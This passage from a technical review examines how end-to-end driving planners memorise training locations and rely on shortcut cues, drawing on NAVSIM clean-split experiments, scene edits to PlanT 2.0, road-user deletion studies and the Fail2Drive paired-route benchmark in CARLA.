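The study by Poh and colleagues is partly a reply to this work. They found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM version 1 lie within four metres of a training scene. They divided all four cities into separate training, validation and test regions, which reduced the overlap to 0.2% and only slightly shrank the training set, from 85,109 scenes to 83,945.

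They trained each planner once on the original training set and once on the clean one, then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The original version had often trained on other drives through the same places, while the clean version had not. Ego-MLP, which uses no camera images and cannot recognise a place, served as a control. The last two columns divide the scenes by whether a drive in the original training set had passed within five metres in the same direction.

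| Planner | Original | Clean | Loss where a training drive passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

This is the best evidence so far that planners memorise places. When trained on the clean set, the three planners with cameras lost points almost entirely on streets in the original training set. If the clean set were simply worse, they should have lost points everywhere. The same pattern appeared within Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh, though for DrivoR in Boston it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Las Vegas had too few places outside the original set for a comparison. Latent TransFuser was the one exception because it gained points at places outside the original set, but that gain came from about ten drives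 by one vehicle in Singapore.

DiffusionDrive scored about seven points higher on scenes it had trained on, and its advantage in places it had trained on was almost as large. Most of the loss came from plans that scored zero, often because the planned path left the road. The share of these plans rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR.

DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser also draw a map as they plan, which gives some view of what they have memorised. About 65% of the mapped area is out of sight of the car's sensors. The original version of DiffusionDrive predicted the road there almost as well as in the visible area, with overlaps of 0.65 and 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match. The clean version scored 0.48 out of sight and 0.54 in the visible area. But map training does not cause the memorising. Without it, the gap between the original and clean versions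 stayed at 5.5 points for DiffusionDrive and widened from 3.5 to 5.8 for Latent TransFuser.

The planners seem to memorise both the road layout and the routes driven on it. At a wide Boston junction without lane markings, every earlier training drive had taken the same path across, and the original versions of both planners followed it. The clean version of Latent TransFuser turned right and left the road. Memory can also override what the cameras show. In another scene, the original versions omitted a drivable area that was visible to the cameras but missing from the dataset's official map. Such memories could help a fleet that stays in its training district, until roadworks change the road layout.

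### Why the Pittsburgh results disagree

Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh test with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser, two planners that use cameras. On recorded Pittsburgh scenes from NAVSIM version 1, each lost about 11 points, compared with 3.3 for Ego-MLP. In the other cities, all three lost less than one point. On recorded Pittsburgh scenes from version 2, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser lost 19 and 16 points.

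One possible reason for the disagreement is the planner, since this repeat did not include DrivoR. But DrivoR also showed the effect in the clean-split experiment, where it lost 9.1 points at Pittsburgh locations that a training drive had passed and 1.4 points at locations that no training drive had passed.

The scoring is a more likely reason. The version 2 score that Löwens and colleagues used combines recorded scenes with a second stage, where software renders new views from positions off the recorded path. A model may not recognise a street in these artificial images, or its memory of the expert's path may not help much from a different starting point. If DrivoR lost points on the recorded scenes, it must have gained on the rendered ones. Chance could also explain the result, since Latent TransFuser's loss on the version 1 scenes ranged from 5.4 to 14.8 points depending on which training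 runs the researchers paired. Testing both of Löwens and colleagues' DrivoR models on the recorded scenes alone would help show which explanation is right.

### What could explain the other differences

Mapping scores fall much further than planning scores, probably because planning tolerates more error. In DiffusionDrive, the clean split cut the accuracy of predicted lane centre lines by about two thirds but the planning score by only 7%. A car can follow its lane with a poor map if the errors don't affect its path, but on a narrow street they do. In one Pittsburgh scene, both planners trained on the clean split steered a few decimetres too far left, went outside the drivable area and scored zero.

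This tolerance does not explain why removing Town 13 halved PlanT 2.0's score while removing Towns 11 and 13 left DrivoR's unchanged, since both are planning tests, but route length might. Suppose that training in a town lowers the chance of getting permanently stuck in each scenario from 1.5% to 0.5%. On a Bench2Drive route with one scenario, the chance of finishing without getting stuck rises from 98.5% to 99.5%, a difference too small for a test of 55 routes to detect reliably. On a route with 100 scenarios, it rises from 22% to 61%.

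There is some support for this explanation. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* also tested TransFuser++ on 400 short routes in Town 13, each with a single scenario. Without any training data from the town, the model achieved an ordinary driving score of 85, against 99 for the expert, so it could evidently handle short stretches of an unfamiliar town. But the paper does not report a score on these routes for a version trained on Town 13 data, so we don't know how much familiarity would have helped, if at all.

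The CARLA results could equally be due to lost variety in the training data. None of these studies tested this by removing an equal amount of data from other towns, keeping Town 13, and measuring how far the score on the validation routes fell. On NAVSIM, lost variety is a poor explanation, because the clean training set kept all four cities and the drops in score followed the routes of earlier training drives.

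### Moving to another city

Holding out a whole city is a harsher test than holding out a few streets, because road layouts and driving conventions change as well. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that SparseDrive, trained only on the Boston part of nuScenes, had an average planning error of 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. The streets and the driving side changed together, so their effects cannot be separated in these results.

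Further training on recordings from a new city helps a model drive there. In *RoCA* (2025), further training on Singapore data cut a Boston-trained SparseDrive model's error on turns from 1.06 to 0.79 metres. Some of that gain may come from memorisation if the new training drives passed through the test streets.

Models can also improve in a city from which they have no data. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) adjusted an existing planner using nuPlan recordings from Las Vegas, Boston and Pittsburgh, then tested it in Singapore, where its average sideways error fell from 8.64 to 5.60 metres. *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) kept the planner the same and changed the image encoder. Encoders trained on unlabelled images transferred better between cities than those trained on ImageNet's labels. Neither improvement can come from remembering the test streets,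 so part of the deficit in a new city must have other causes.

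## Editing a scene and watching the planned path

Moving a model to another city changes the streets, signs and traffic at once, so a lower score does not show which of them the model relied on. To isolate one cue, researchers can change a single thing in a trained model's input and compare the plans, as Li and colleagues did when they gave VAD a false speed. Researchers can also edit the scene this way by moving an obstacle, turning the car in its lane or deleting other road users.

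Some edits, such as removing a car parked in a distant side street, should not change the plan. If the plan changes anyway, the model was depending on something irrelevant. Other edits should change it, such as moving an obstacle out of the self-driving car's lane, and if the plan stays the same, the model was not using the obstacle's position. Researchers need both tests because a planner that always drove straight ahead would pass the first one.

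The experimenter also has to know how the car should respond to the edited scene. This is easy when the edit moves roadworks to another lane, but much harder when it removes dozens of cars from a busy junction.

### A planner that is easy to edit

Moving a lorry convincingly in a camera image requires repainting the background and shadows, and the lidar points have to be changed to match. Gerstenecker and colleagues avoided this by studying PlanT 2.0, their privileged planner for CARLA. Its input is a list of nearby objects, each with a class, a speed and a box that gives its position, size and heading, so they can move a lorry by changing two numbers. The planner also receives the route ahead, a coarse map of the road and the speed limit, but not the car's own speed.

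PlanT 2.0 outputs a path of evenly spaced points for steering and eight waypoints for speed. The waypoints are the car's intended positions at quarter-second intervals over the next two seconds, so waypoints 2.5 metres apart mean a speed of 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h.

The planner learned from about 500,000 samples of driving by PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert. It scores 92.4 for driving on Bench2Drive, against the expert's 97.0, so these are the failures of a capable model. Many of the routes it still failed required driving around an obstacle, and most of the edits involve such scenes.

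### Roadworks in the wrong place

In the original scene, roadworks block the car's lane, with a warning sign in front and cones behind it. PlanT 2.0 correctly plans a path around them. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. It also changed its path when the roadworks stood off to the right. When the researchers removed the cones but left the sign in the lane, the planner did not react.

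They trace this to the small range of obstacles in CARLA's scenarios. All the static objects in PlanT 2.0's input come from construction sites, because no other static obstacles currently affect driving in CARLA. Cones therefore predict lane changes so reliably that training does little to make the network use the cones' lane or the sign that always accompanies them.

Another of their experiments gives weak evidence for the same conclusion. Removing the road map from the planner's input changed its Bench2Drive score from 92.4 to 93.3, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The researchers suspect that a planner can solve many CARLA scenarios without any awareness of its surroundings.

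### Lane changes learned by heart

A driver who notices an obstacle late has to steer more sharply. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested whether PlanT 2.0 does the same by placing the car at different distances from a construction site. At moderate distances, it planned a good path. At shorter distances, it planned roughly the same gentle lane change, which now ran into the obstacle.

The recordings contain almost no other kind of lane change because only a few scenarios require a lane change and PDM-Lite, which is deterministic, produces the same manoeuvre each time. A network can fit such data by memorising the shape of the path without learning how the shape should depend on distance.

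The expert's habits also explain some collisions in unedited drives, where the car grazed an obstacle while passing it, usually because it returned to its lane too early. The expert, PDM-Lite, does not have this problem and uses the same steering software as PlanT 2.0, so the fault lies in PlanT 2.0's planned path. PDM-Lite passes very close to obstacles, which is safe for it because it knows their exact positions and follows its own rules exactly. An imitator that copies the path with an error of a few centimetres may hit something.

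### A turned car as a sign of a clear road

A car passing an obstacle on a two-way road must wait for oncoming traffic before pulling out. Gerstenecker and colleagues took four such scenes where oncoming traffic made overtaking unsafe and rotated the car by increasing amounts. The planner waited while the car pointed along its lane, but when the rotation reached about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving, although the oncoming traffic was still there.

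PDM-Lite starts to turn only when the road is clear, and the dataset contains only successful drives, so every recorded car that begins to turn out completes the manoeuvre. The rule "if turned, go" fits these recordings without error, and the data contain no examples from which the planner could learn to abandon an overtaking manoeuvre when a car appears. Like de Haan and colleagues' brake light, the turn is an effect of the expert's decision, but the imitator uses it to infer that the road is clear.

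### Braking for a parked car before it moves

In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the approaching vehicle. The expert brakes once this happens. But PlanT 2.0 learns to predict positions two seconds ahead, so training rewards it for slowing before the parked car has moved. It can anticipate the event from the arrangement of parked cars, which is unique to this scenario.

Gerstenecker and colleagues edited a single recorded scene to place the car at different distances from a parked car. The planned speed correctly fell as the distance shrank. Below six metres, however, the planned speed jumped to 36 km/h, even though the parked car was still about to pull out.

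CARLA contributes to this situation because it times the parked car's departure by the approaching vehicle's speed. A planner that brakes early therefore delays the departure, and its vehicle arrives close to a parked car that has not yet moved. The expert never brakes early, so the recordings contain no late departures and no examples of waiting for one.

### What the records and inputs leave out

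After a collision, PlanT 2.0 often kept accelerating and hit something else. Its training data contains no crashes from which it could learn a better response. The researchers also filtered out collisions that happened while the expert's car was standing still, which CARLA does not penalise. This makes sense for imitating good driving, but it leaves the model's behaviour after a crash undefined. Driving on can improve the benchmark score, because the car may get clear and finish its route.

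Other failures come from the model's inputs. When a pedestrian crossed the road, raising the speed limit from 50 to 100 and then 120 km/h moved the planned stopping point closer to the pedestrian. PlanT 2.0 does not receive its own speed, and Gerstenecker and colleagues infer that it uses the speed limit as a substitute for speed, since a faster car needs a longer distance to stop. A slow car on a fast road may then brake too late. Adding the car's speed as an input lowered overall performance in preliminary tests, which the researchers attribute to causal confusion.

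PlanT 2.0 also kept hitting fences on narrow country roads when oncoming vehicles strayed into its lane. The expert accounts for the fences, but the planner's input does not include them. More recordings would not solve this, because the network would still receive no information about whether a fence is there.

### From a bad plan to a fault in the data

Gerstenecker and colleagues inferred these causes by comparing the failures with the recordings and the expert's rules. They recommend more kinds of obstacle, a less predictable expert and wider safety margins, but did not test the inferred causes by retraining the planner on data with those changes. The evidence is strongest for the rotation cue, because the training data already included samples with the car slightly shifted and rotated, and the researchers report that these reduced the planner's dependence on its rotation without removing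 it.

The data is probably only part of the cause in the parked-car case. A planner that doesn't receive its own speed cannot distinguish rolling towards the parked car from being stopped. Recordings of late departures might train it to wait in both cases, but a different set of inputs might have the same effect.

An edited scene can also be unlike anything in training. A failure there shows that the learned rule breaks, but not how often a car would meet such a scene. CARLA's construction sites always have cones, so a sign without them tests the cone shortcut but also presents a new arrangement of objects. The parked-car edit is less artificial, because the planner's own early braking leads to that situation. *Fail2Drive*, a later study by the same researchers, confirmed the cone finding in closed-loop drives.

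PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects, so its failures don't show whether a camera-based model would make the same mistakes. The researchers expect most of the findings to carry over to camera-based models in CARLA, because the causes lie in the recordings and the expert. That is plausible for models trained on PDM-Lite's driving. The researchers are more cautious about real roads, where roadworks vary far more and drivers change lanes in different ways.

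### Deleting road users from real recordings

Deletion experiments on real traffic predate PlanT 2.0. *CausalAgents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested forecasting models, which predict a vehicle's path from a map and the tracked positions of everyone nearby. The vehicle was the self-driving car that recorded the data, so the task resembles behaviour cloning with privileged inputs.

The researchers asked five people to review each 20-second scene in the validation part of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and mark every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian that they thought had influenced the car, including doubtful cases. A road user counted as relevant if at least one person marked it. Even so, only 13% of road users were relevant on average. The relevant ones were an average of 28 metres from the car, compared with 49 metres for all road users.

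Roelofs and colleagues then deleted everyone else and ran the models again. Each model outputs six possible paths, and its error is the average distance between the true path and the closest of the six.

| Forecasting model | Error, full scene | Error after deletion | Average change per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m (37.5%) |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m (26.8%) |
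| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m (25.7%) |

The last column shows the average size of the change in error, regardless of whether the error rose or fell. If deletion raised the error from 0.4 to 0.6 metres in one scene and lowered it from 0.4 to 0.2 metres in another, the average error would stay the same, but the average change would be 0.2 metres. Increases and decreases also partly cancelled out in the real scenes, where the forecasts became only 3% to 6% worse overall and improved in 43% of scenes. The figure of 25% to 38%, which the paper emphasises, is therefore a much better measure of how unstable the forecasts are than of how inaccurate they become.

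The error hardly changed in most scenes, but in a few it shifted by more than a metre, and sometimes by as much as eight. In one example, SceneTransformer correctly included a right turn among its six paths, but missed it once the irrelevant road users were removed.

The models distinguished between relevant and irrelevant road users to some extent. Deleting the relevant ones changed the error by 0.145 metres on average across models, and deleting all the irrelevant ones changed it by 0.131. But there are many more irrelevant road users, and when the researchers deleted only as many of them as there were relevant ones, the change was 0.051 metres, about a third of the change from deleting the relevant ones.

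### Why the forecasts change

Roelofs and colleagues offer several explanations, only some of which involve a spurious correlation between other road users and the car's path. A model may have overfitted to details such as the number of cars in a distant car park, and models did become more sensitive to deletion as they overfitted the training data. A model may also use other vehicles to work out where the road runs, even though it has a map. After some deletions, the predicted paths broke the rules of the road layout. Another possible explanation is that the emptied scenes are unlike the busy ones in training.

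Unlike PlanT 2.0's researchers, they also changed the training data. They trained a version of MultiPath++ to forecast all road users, deleting each stationary one from the training scenes with a probability of 10%. The average change per scene fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres, and the error on full scenes fell from 0.900 to 0.819. In a separate experiment, random deletion guided by the human labels reduced the change from 0.150 to 0.138 metres, but only from 38% to 37% of the model's error. Training on larger portions of the dataset also reduced the change. These results fit the overfitting explanation, but random deletion also makes sparse scenes more familiar to the model, so they do not rule out unfamiliarity as the explanation.

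### Problems with the labels and the choice of scenes

The experiment assumes that the car would have driven the same way without the deleted road users. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) questions this, because a pedestrian can affect someone indirectly, for example by making a second pedestrian step into that person's path. The labellers in *CausalAgents* did not have to trace such chains. In a queue of five cars, they were expected to mark only the one directly in front.

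Rahimi and colleagues measured the true effect of deletions by simulating crowds of pedestrians and rerunning each scene with some of them removed. Removing one pedestrian classed as irrelevant had almost no effect, by definition, but removing more than two such pedestrians together often changed how the others walked. So when a forecast shifts after dozens of deletions, part of the shift may be correct. In these simulations, recent forecasting models were fairly resistant to the removal of irrelevant pedestrians but had more trouble with indirect influence. However, pedestrians in an open space only loosely resemble traffic, and the simulation does not show how many of the Waymo labels are wrong.

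The choice of scenes can also exaggerate the effect. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) used the same labels to build a harder test. They held out the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant road users, deleted those road users and tested models trained on the remaining, unedited scenes. For four standard models, the error at the end of the forecast was 21% to 27% higher than on ordinary validation scenes. It also rose 12% for a simple model that receives only the car's own past path. Deleting other road users cannot affect that model, so its extra error must come from the held-out scenes being harder to forecast. The same difficulty may explain about half of the rise in the other models' errors.

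### Which road users help a forecast

Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, repeated the deletions on two newer models, MTR and EDA. Deleting the irrelevant road users changed the error per scene by 12.7% for MTR and 17.0% for EDA, compared with 61.7% and 72.7% when the relevant ones were deleted. The newer models look steadier than the 2022 models, but they were trained differently, so the comparison is rough.

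They also measured the contribution of each road user separately, with a method from game theory called the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the set of surrounding road users and $v(S)$ is the forecast's error when the model receives only those in $S$. The formula averages the effect of adding road user $i$ over every order in which they could all be added. Suppose the error is 1.2 metres with no surrounding road users, 1.0 with only a van, 1.3 with only a cyclist and 1.0 with both. Adding the van lowers the error by 0.2 metres if it comes first and by 0.3 if it comes second, so its value is −0.25. The cyclist's value is +0.05, so including the cyclist makes the forecast slightly worse on average.

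On nuScenes, a few road users improved the forecasts of a model called QEANet and many made them worse. The error was 1.12 metres with no other road users in the input, 1.05 with all of them and 0.96 with only the helpful ones. The 0.96 figure overstates the benefit because the researchers identified the helpful road users by comparing the forecasts with the true path, which would lower the error even if the road users' effects were random. On the Waymo data, the same selection only lowered the error of another model, MTR, from 0.700 to 0.695 metres.

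Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times on the same data with different random seeds. The five copies agreed about which road users were helpful only slightly more often than chance, although each copy was consistent with itself. If the model had learned who influences whom, the copies should have agreed. Because they differ, an edit that exposes a shortcut in one copy may not expose it in another.

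### Hiding irrelevant road users

If irrelevant road users disturb a model, an engineer can try to hide them from it. *Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) builds this into training. One part of the model infers from past movements which road users influence each other, and a gate blocks information from the rest. A penalty on the number of links makes the model selective. The paper reports up to 54% less sensitivity to irrelevant road users without a significant loss of accuracy. The model infers the links using Granger causality, the test Samsami and colleagues used to select the causes of speed, so two cars that merely travel in convoy could still appear connected.

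Jost and colleagues tried a more general limit on how much information about other road users a model can use. The limit reduced MTR's sensitivity to irrelevant road users from 12.7% to 11.6%, but it also reduced sensitivity to relevant ones from 61.7% to 58.1%. They acknowledge that the model got no better at distinguishing relevant road users from irrelevant ones.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, propose a method that needs no retraining. It hides suspicious objects from a finished planner and plans again. To find them, the method first removes each detected object in turn and measures how far the planned path moves. Dividing by the largest movement in the scene gives the object's influence $\tilde{I}_i$, between 0 and 1. A second number estimates whether the object could physically matter:

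$$\rho_i = c_i \cdot \max(\pi_i, \tau_i) \cdot \omega_i$$

The detector's confidence is $c_i$. The overlap of the object's present and projected positions with the car's corridor is $\pi_i$, and $\tau_i$ grows as a collision gets nearer in time. The weight $\omega_i$ depends on the type of object and is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. The method then calculates a suspicion score,

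$$\text{score}_i = \tilde{I}_i\,(1 - \rho_i)$$

and hides every object that scores above 0.5. Any object with $\rho_i$ of at least 0.6 scores zero, however strong its influence. A van parked far from the road with an influence of 0.9 and a $\rho$ of 0.05 would score 0.86, so the planner would have to plan without it. A car directly ahead with a $\rho$ of 0.8 would always stay. The full formula has another factor for objects whose influence varies between environments, but the tests on single scenes could not use it.

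Guo and colleagues first tried the method on 400 artificial scenes with a hand-written planner, which they programmed to brake for roadside mailboxes and, in sunshine, for billboards. Of the objects the method flagged, 95% were ones the planner wrongly relied on, and the method found 89% of all such objects. Flagging objects by influence alone was right only 34% of the time, because the planner also reacts strongly to real hazards. The test favours the method, because the planner brakes for real hazards according to their position and time to collision, the same quantities that determine $\rho$.

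Guo and colleagues then applied the method to SparseDrive on 81 frames from nuScenes. Removing an object that could plausibly matter moved the planned path 9.5 times as far, on average, as removing one that could not. When they considered only the most influential object in each frame that could not plausibly matter, removing it moved the path about as far as removing an average object that could. They regard this as occasional severe reliance on spurious cues, but they are comparing the highest of dozens of values with an average, and some values would be high by chance.

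| SparseDrive on nuScenes | L2 error | Stability | Objects hidden per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.89 m | 0.887 | 0 |
| Most influential objects hidden | 0.99 m | 0.881 | 2.26 |
| Influential but implausible objects hidden | 0.96 m | 0.896 | 1.63 |

Stability measures how little the plan changes when the researchers delete the objects with a low $\rho$, with 1 meaning no change. The gain was only 0.009, and Guo and colleagues call it an upper bound because the method has already hidden some of the objects that the test deletes, so the score can rise whether or not hiding them was right. On the artificial scenes, they could avoid this problem by inserting a new irrelevant object, and the method raised stability from 0.82 to 0.97.

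Hiding the objects also increased SparseDrive's L2 error by seven centimetres. Guo and colleagues argue that L2 error cannot measure whether a planner relies on the right cues. They may be right, but the hidden objects may also have been useful. A row of parked cars shows where the road runs, even if none of them moves. Only a closed-loop test could show whether the planner drives more safely without them, and Guo and colleagues have not run one.

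The estimate of what can physically matter can also miss a relevant vehicle. A stationary car beside the lane gets a low $\rho$ until it starts to move, so in a scene like the one where PlanT 2.0 planned 36 km/h, the method could hide the parked car just before the car pulls out. However, the method did sometimes flag slow, distant vehicles that were about to cut in.

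## Driving paired routes that differ in one respect

Editing a model's input shows how its planned path changes at one moment, but not whether the car would go on to hit something. Testing that requires closed-loop driving, and a fair comparison requires two drives, one through a familiar scene and one through an altered version of it. Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark that Gerstenecker and colleagues released in April 2026, has 100 such pairs of routes.

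### How the pairs work

All 200 routes are in Town 13, and they average 219 metres. The familiar route in each pair has either a standard CARLA scenario or an open road. The altered route keeps the same stretch of road, traffic and destination but changes one thing, such as replacing a crossing pedestrian with a deer. The changes belong to 17 new scenario classes. The benchmark's rules forbid training on these classes but allow models pretrained on outside images and text.

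Pairing routes removes a weakness of the tests on held-out towns, where scores might have dropped because the new streets were harder to drive. In Fail2Drive, a narrow road or an awkward junction affects both routes in a pair equally, so a consistent difference between their scores must come from the one thing that was changed.

To check whether the altered routes were possible to drive, the researchers used PDMLite-F2D, a version of the rule-based expert PDM-Lite. It completed 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the altered ones without an infraction, which means nearly all the altered routes have a solution. The researchers had extended the program to handle the new scenarios, so this result is not evidence that hand-written rules generalise better than learned ones. The program is also given the position of every object, so its success does not prove that a camera would reveal enough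 to solve the route.

The benchmark uses Bench2Drive's driving score (DS) and success rate (SR), and combines them in a harmonic mean:

$$\text{HM} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{DS} \cdot \text{SR}}{\text{DS} + \text{SR}}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A value of zero means no drive succeeded, even if the car covered most of the distance.

### Results for seven learned models

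Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven models, each with three random seeds. TCP and SimLingo use one front camera, while UniAD, ORION and HiP-AD use six. TransFuser++ combines a camera with lidar, and PlanT 2.0 is the privileged planner from the editing experiments. SimLingo and ORION build on pretrained language models.

| Model | Success, familiar | Success, altered | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
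| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| ORION | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |

The success rate fell by an average of 22.8%, or about 15 percentage points. The driving score fell by only 8.6% on average, because a car that hits something and drives on keeps much of its score. PlanT 2.0 was the best learned model on the familiar routes but, despite receiving the true positions of objects, fell behind TransFuser++ on the altered ones.

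A small relative drop can simply reflect a low starting score. ORION had the smallest drop, but it had already failed almost half the familiar routes. UniAD's harmonic mean rose by 84% on routes with unfamiliar obstacles to steer around, but only to 13.0. The researchers therefore analysed the types of change using only the four models that scored above 70 on the familiar routes. The table gives their harmonic means on the altered routes, with the change from the familiar routes in brackets.

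| What changed | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar behaviour needed | 42.6 (−46.6%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) | −53.6% |
| Unfamiliar obstacle to steer around | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) | −33.6% |
| Unfamiliar thing to brake for | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) | −7.2% |
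| Irrelevant object added | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 82.9 (−13.7%) | −4.4% |

### Steering around obstacles

The clearest failures occurred at roadworks with an element removed. PlanT 2.0 had a harmonic mean of 100 on the standard roadworks, but its score fell to zero when the researchers removed the cones and left the large warning sign in the lane. This closed-loop result confirms what the edits to PlanT 2.0's input had suggested. TransFuser++ relied on the main warning sign instead, and its score fell from 33.15 to zero when that sign was missing.

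The result for TransFuser++ is weaker evidence, because the model already failed most of the drives with the sign in place. The researchers suggest that it had overfitted to how CARLA's roadworks appear in lidar data, since SimLingo, which has no lidar, fell only from 75.74 to 56.12. But the two models differ in many other ways. A better test would be to remove the sign from the lidar data alone, and then from the camera image alone.

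Obstacles that CARLA does not normally place in the road caused problems for more of the models. HiP-AD, PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo all had harmonic means between 11 and 12 on these routes, and TransFuser++ had 22.78. In one collision, the obstacle was clearly visible in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but the model detected no object there. Many of the new objects come from the same collection as CARLA's own, so an unusual visual style is unlikely to explain the failures.

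Cars parked at odd angles exposed a related fault in perception. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often predicted CARLA's usual angle for these cars. The models sometimes still drove around them successfully, so a perception error does not always cause a crash.

### Braking and ignoring distractions

Models performed much better when they only had to slow down for something unfamiliar. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD responded more reliably to deer and zebras, whose long legs resemble a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD sometimes detected an animal as a pedestrian and drew the box around its legs. The models had evidently learned a cue that also works for some animals, but not a general rule to brake for anything in the road.

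In CARLA's standard scenarios, only emergency vehicles take the test car's right of way. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 crashed more often when an ordinary car did so instead. When stickers or snow covered part of a stop sign, the share of SimLingo's drives with a stop-sign infraction rose from 6% to 33%. SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises, so the increase is little evidence that it would run a stop sign.

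Irrelevant objects, such as crowds on the pavement or a picture of a child on a bus stop, caused few failures. PlanT 2.0 was the main exception, swerving for roadworks in a neighbouring lane and for a single mailbox on the centre line, where a cone might stand in a standard CARLA scenario. SimLingo slowed and prepared to change lane for the roadworks, but usually drove on. Both models were about 10% slower on these altered routes, but the success rate does not reflect this slowdown.

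These cases are based on few drives. With 100 pairs and 17 classes, each class has about six pairs on average, and any one variation has fewer. CARLA is also not fully repeatable. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) reports that five runs of one scenario with the same seed produced two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. Chance is unlikely to explain PlanT 2.0's fall from 100 to zero, but it could explain part of SimLingo's smaller loss at the roadworks.

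### Blocked roads and walking pedestrians

The largest drops came from scenes that required behaviour that was rare or absent in the models' training data. In one class, lorries, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car has to wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean was 69.5% lower than on the familiar routes, and TransFuser++'s was 26.7% lower. In one drive, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle in its path but planned to continue at full speed.

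A second class replaces the vehicles with a wall, and all four models fell from about 100 to zero. Four of the five walls show a photograph of a road. At one of these, SimLingo adjusted its path to the road in the photograph and identified a vehicle in it. The fifth wall is plain brick, and a harmonic mean of zero means that the models failed there too, so the photographs can't be the whole explanation. In another drive, SimLingo reacted to a wall by trying to change lanes to get past it, and crashed.

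On other routes, a small group of pedestrians walks along the lane ahead, and the car should follow slowly or overtake safely. SimLingo's score fell from 98.50 to 19.68, and it collided in 87% of the drives. The text it generated often described a nonexistent car or cyclist ahead. It planned a lower speed but still got too close and hit the pedestrians when they paused. Gerstenecker and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the language used in training.

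### A shortcut or a missing skill?

A model that has learned a shortcut can perform a manoeuvre but starts it in response to the wrong cue, whereas a model with a missing skill has not learned the manoeuvre. The two faults can produce the same crash, but they need different training data. Correcting a shortcut requires examples in which the wrong cue appears without the manoeuvre or the manoeuvre happens without that cue, while teaching a missing skill requires demonstrations of the manoeuvre.

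PlanT 2.0's response to cones is a shortcut. The model drove around standard roadworks perfectly, so it could make the maneuver, but it failed to drive around them when the cones were gone. It also swerved when roadworks or a cone-like object stood where no swerve was needed. SimLingo's and PlanT 2.0's failures to yield to ordinary cars also point to a shortcut, because both models yielded more reliably when an emergency vehicle made the same movement.

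The failures at the wall and the blocked road look more like missing skills. The familiar routes in these pairs are empty, as they are for the walking pedestrians, so a good score there shows only that the model can follow an open road. CARLA's training scenarios contain obstacles that a car can pass, but none that require it to stop and wait. The 53.6% drop therefore measures the effect of adding an unfamiliar task rather than changing a cue within a familiar one. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute PlanT 2.0's failures at blocked roads to overfitting to the exact size and position of obstacles, but a comparison with an empty route cannot test that. A better paired route would block the same road in a way that the model already stops for.

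Bulat and colleagues come closer to such a test. They parked two cars on opposite sides of a road in CARLA and narrowed the gap between them in twelve steps, from 3.64 metres to zero. At each width, they measured how often a model tried to get through (commitment) and how often it got through without contact (competence). They counted the four narrowest gaps as blocked and tested each three times. TransFuser++ stopped in all 12 runs and HiP-AD in 11. SimLingo never stopped. One of three trained copies of PlanT 2.0 stopped three times, and the other two never stopped.

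TransFuser++ can therefore stop when parked cars block the road. Its failures in Fail2Drive must depend partly on how the blockage looks or is arranged, which makes a shortcut a more likely explanation. For SimLingo, a missing skill remains the simpler explanation.

Bulat and colleagues also tested whether the type of object matters when its position does not change. They placed each of 14 objects half a metre into the lane, leaving about eight metres of free road. TransFuser v6 did not drive past a vending machine and a plastic chair in two of three runs each, but drove past the other twelve objects every time. TransFuser++, SimLingo and HiP-AD drove past every object. TransFuser v6 appears to respond to the object rather than the available space, but four failures in 42 runs are too few to be sure.

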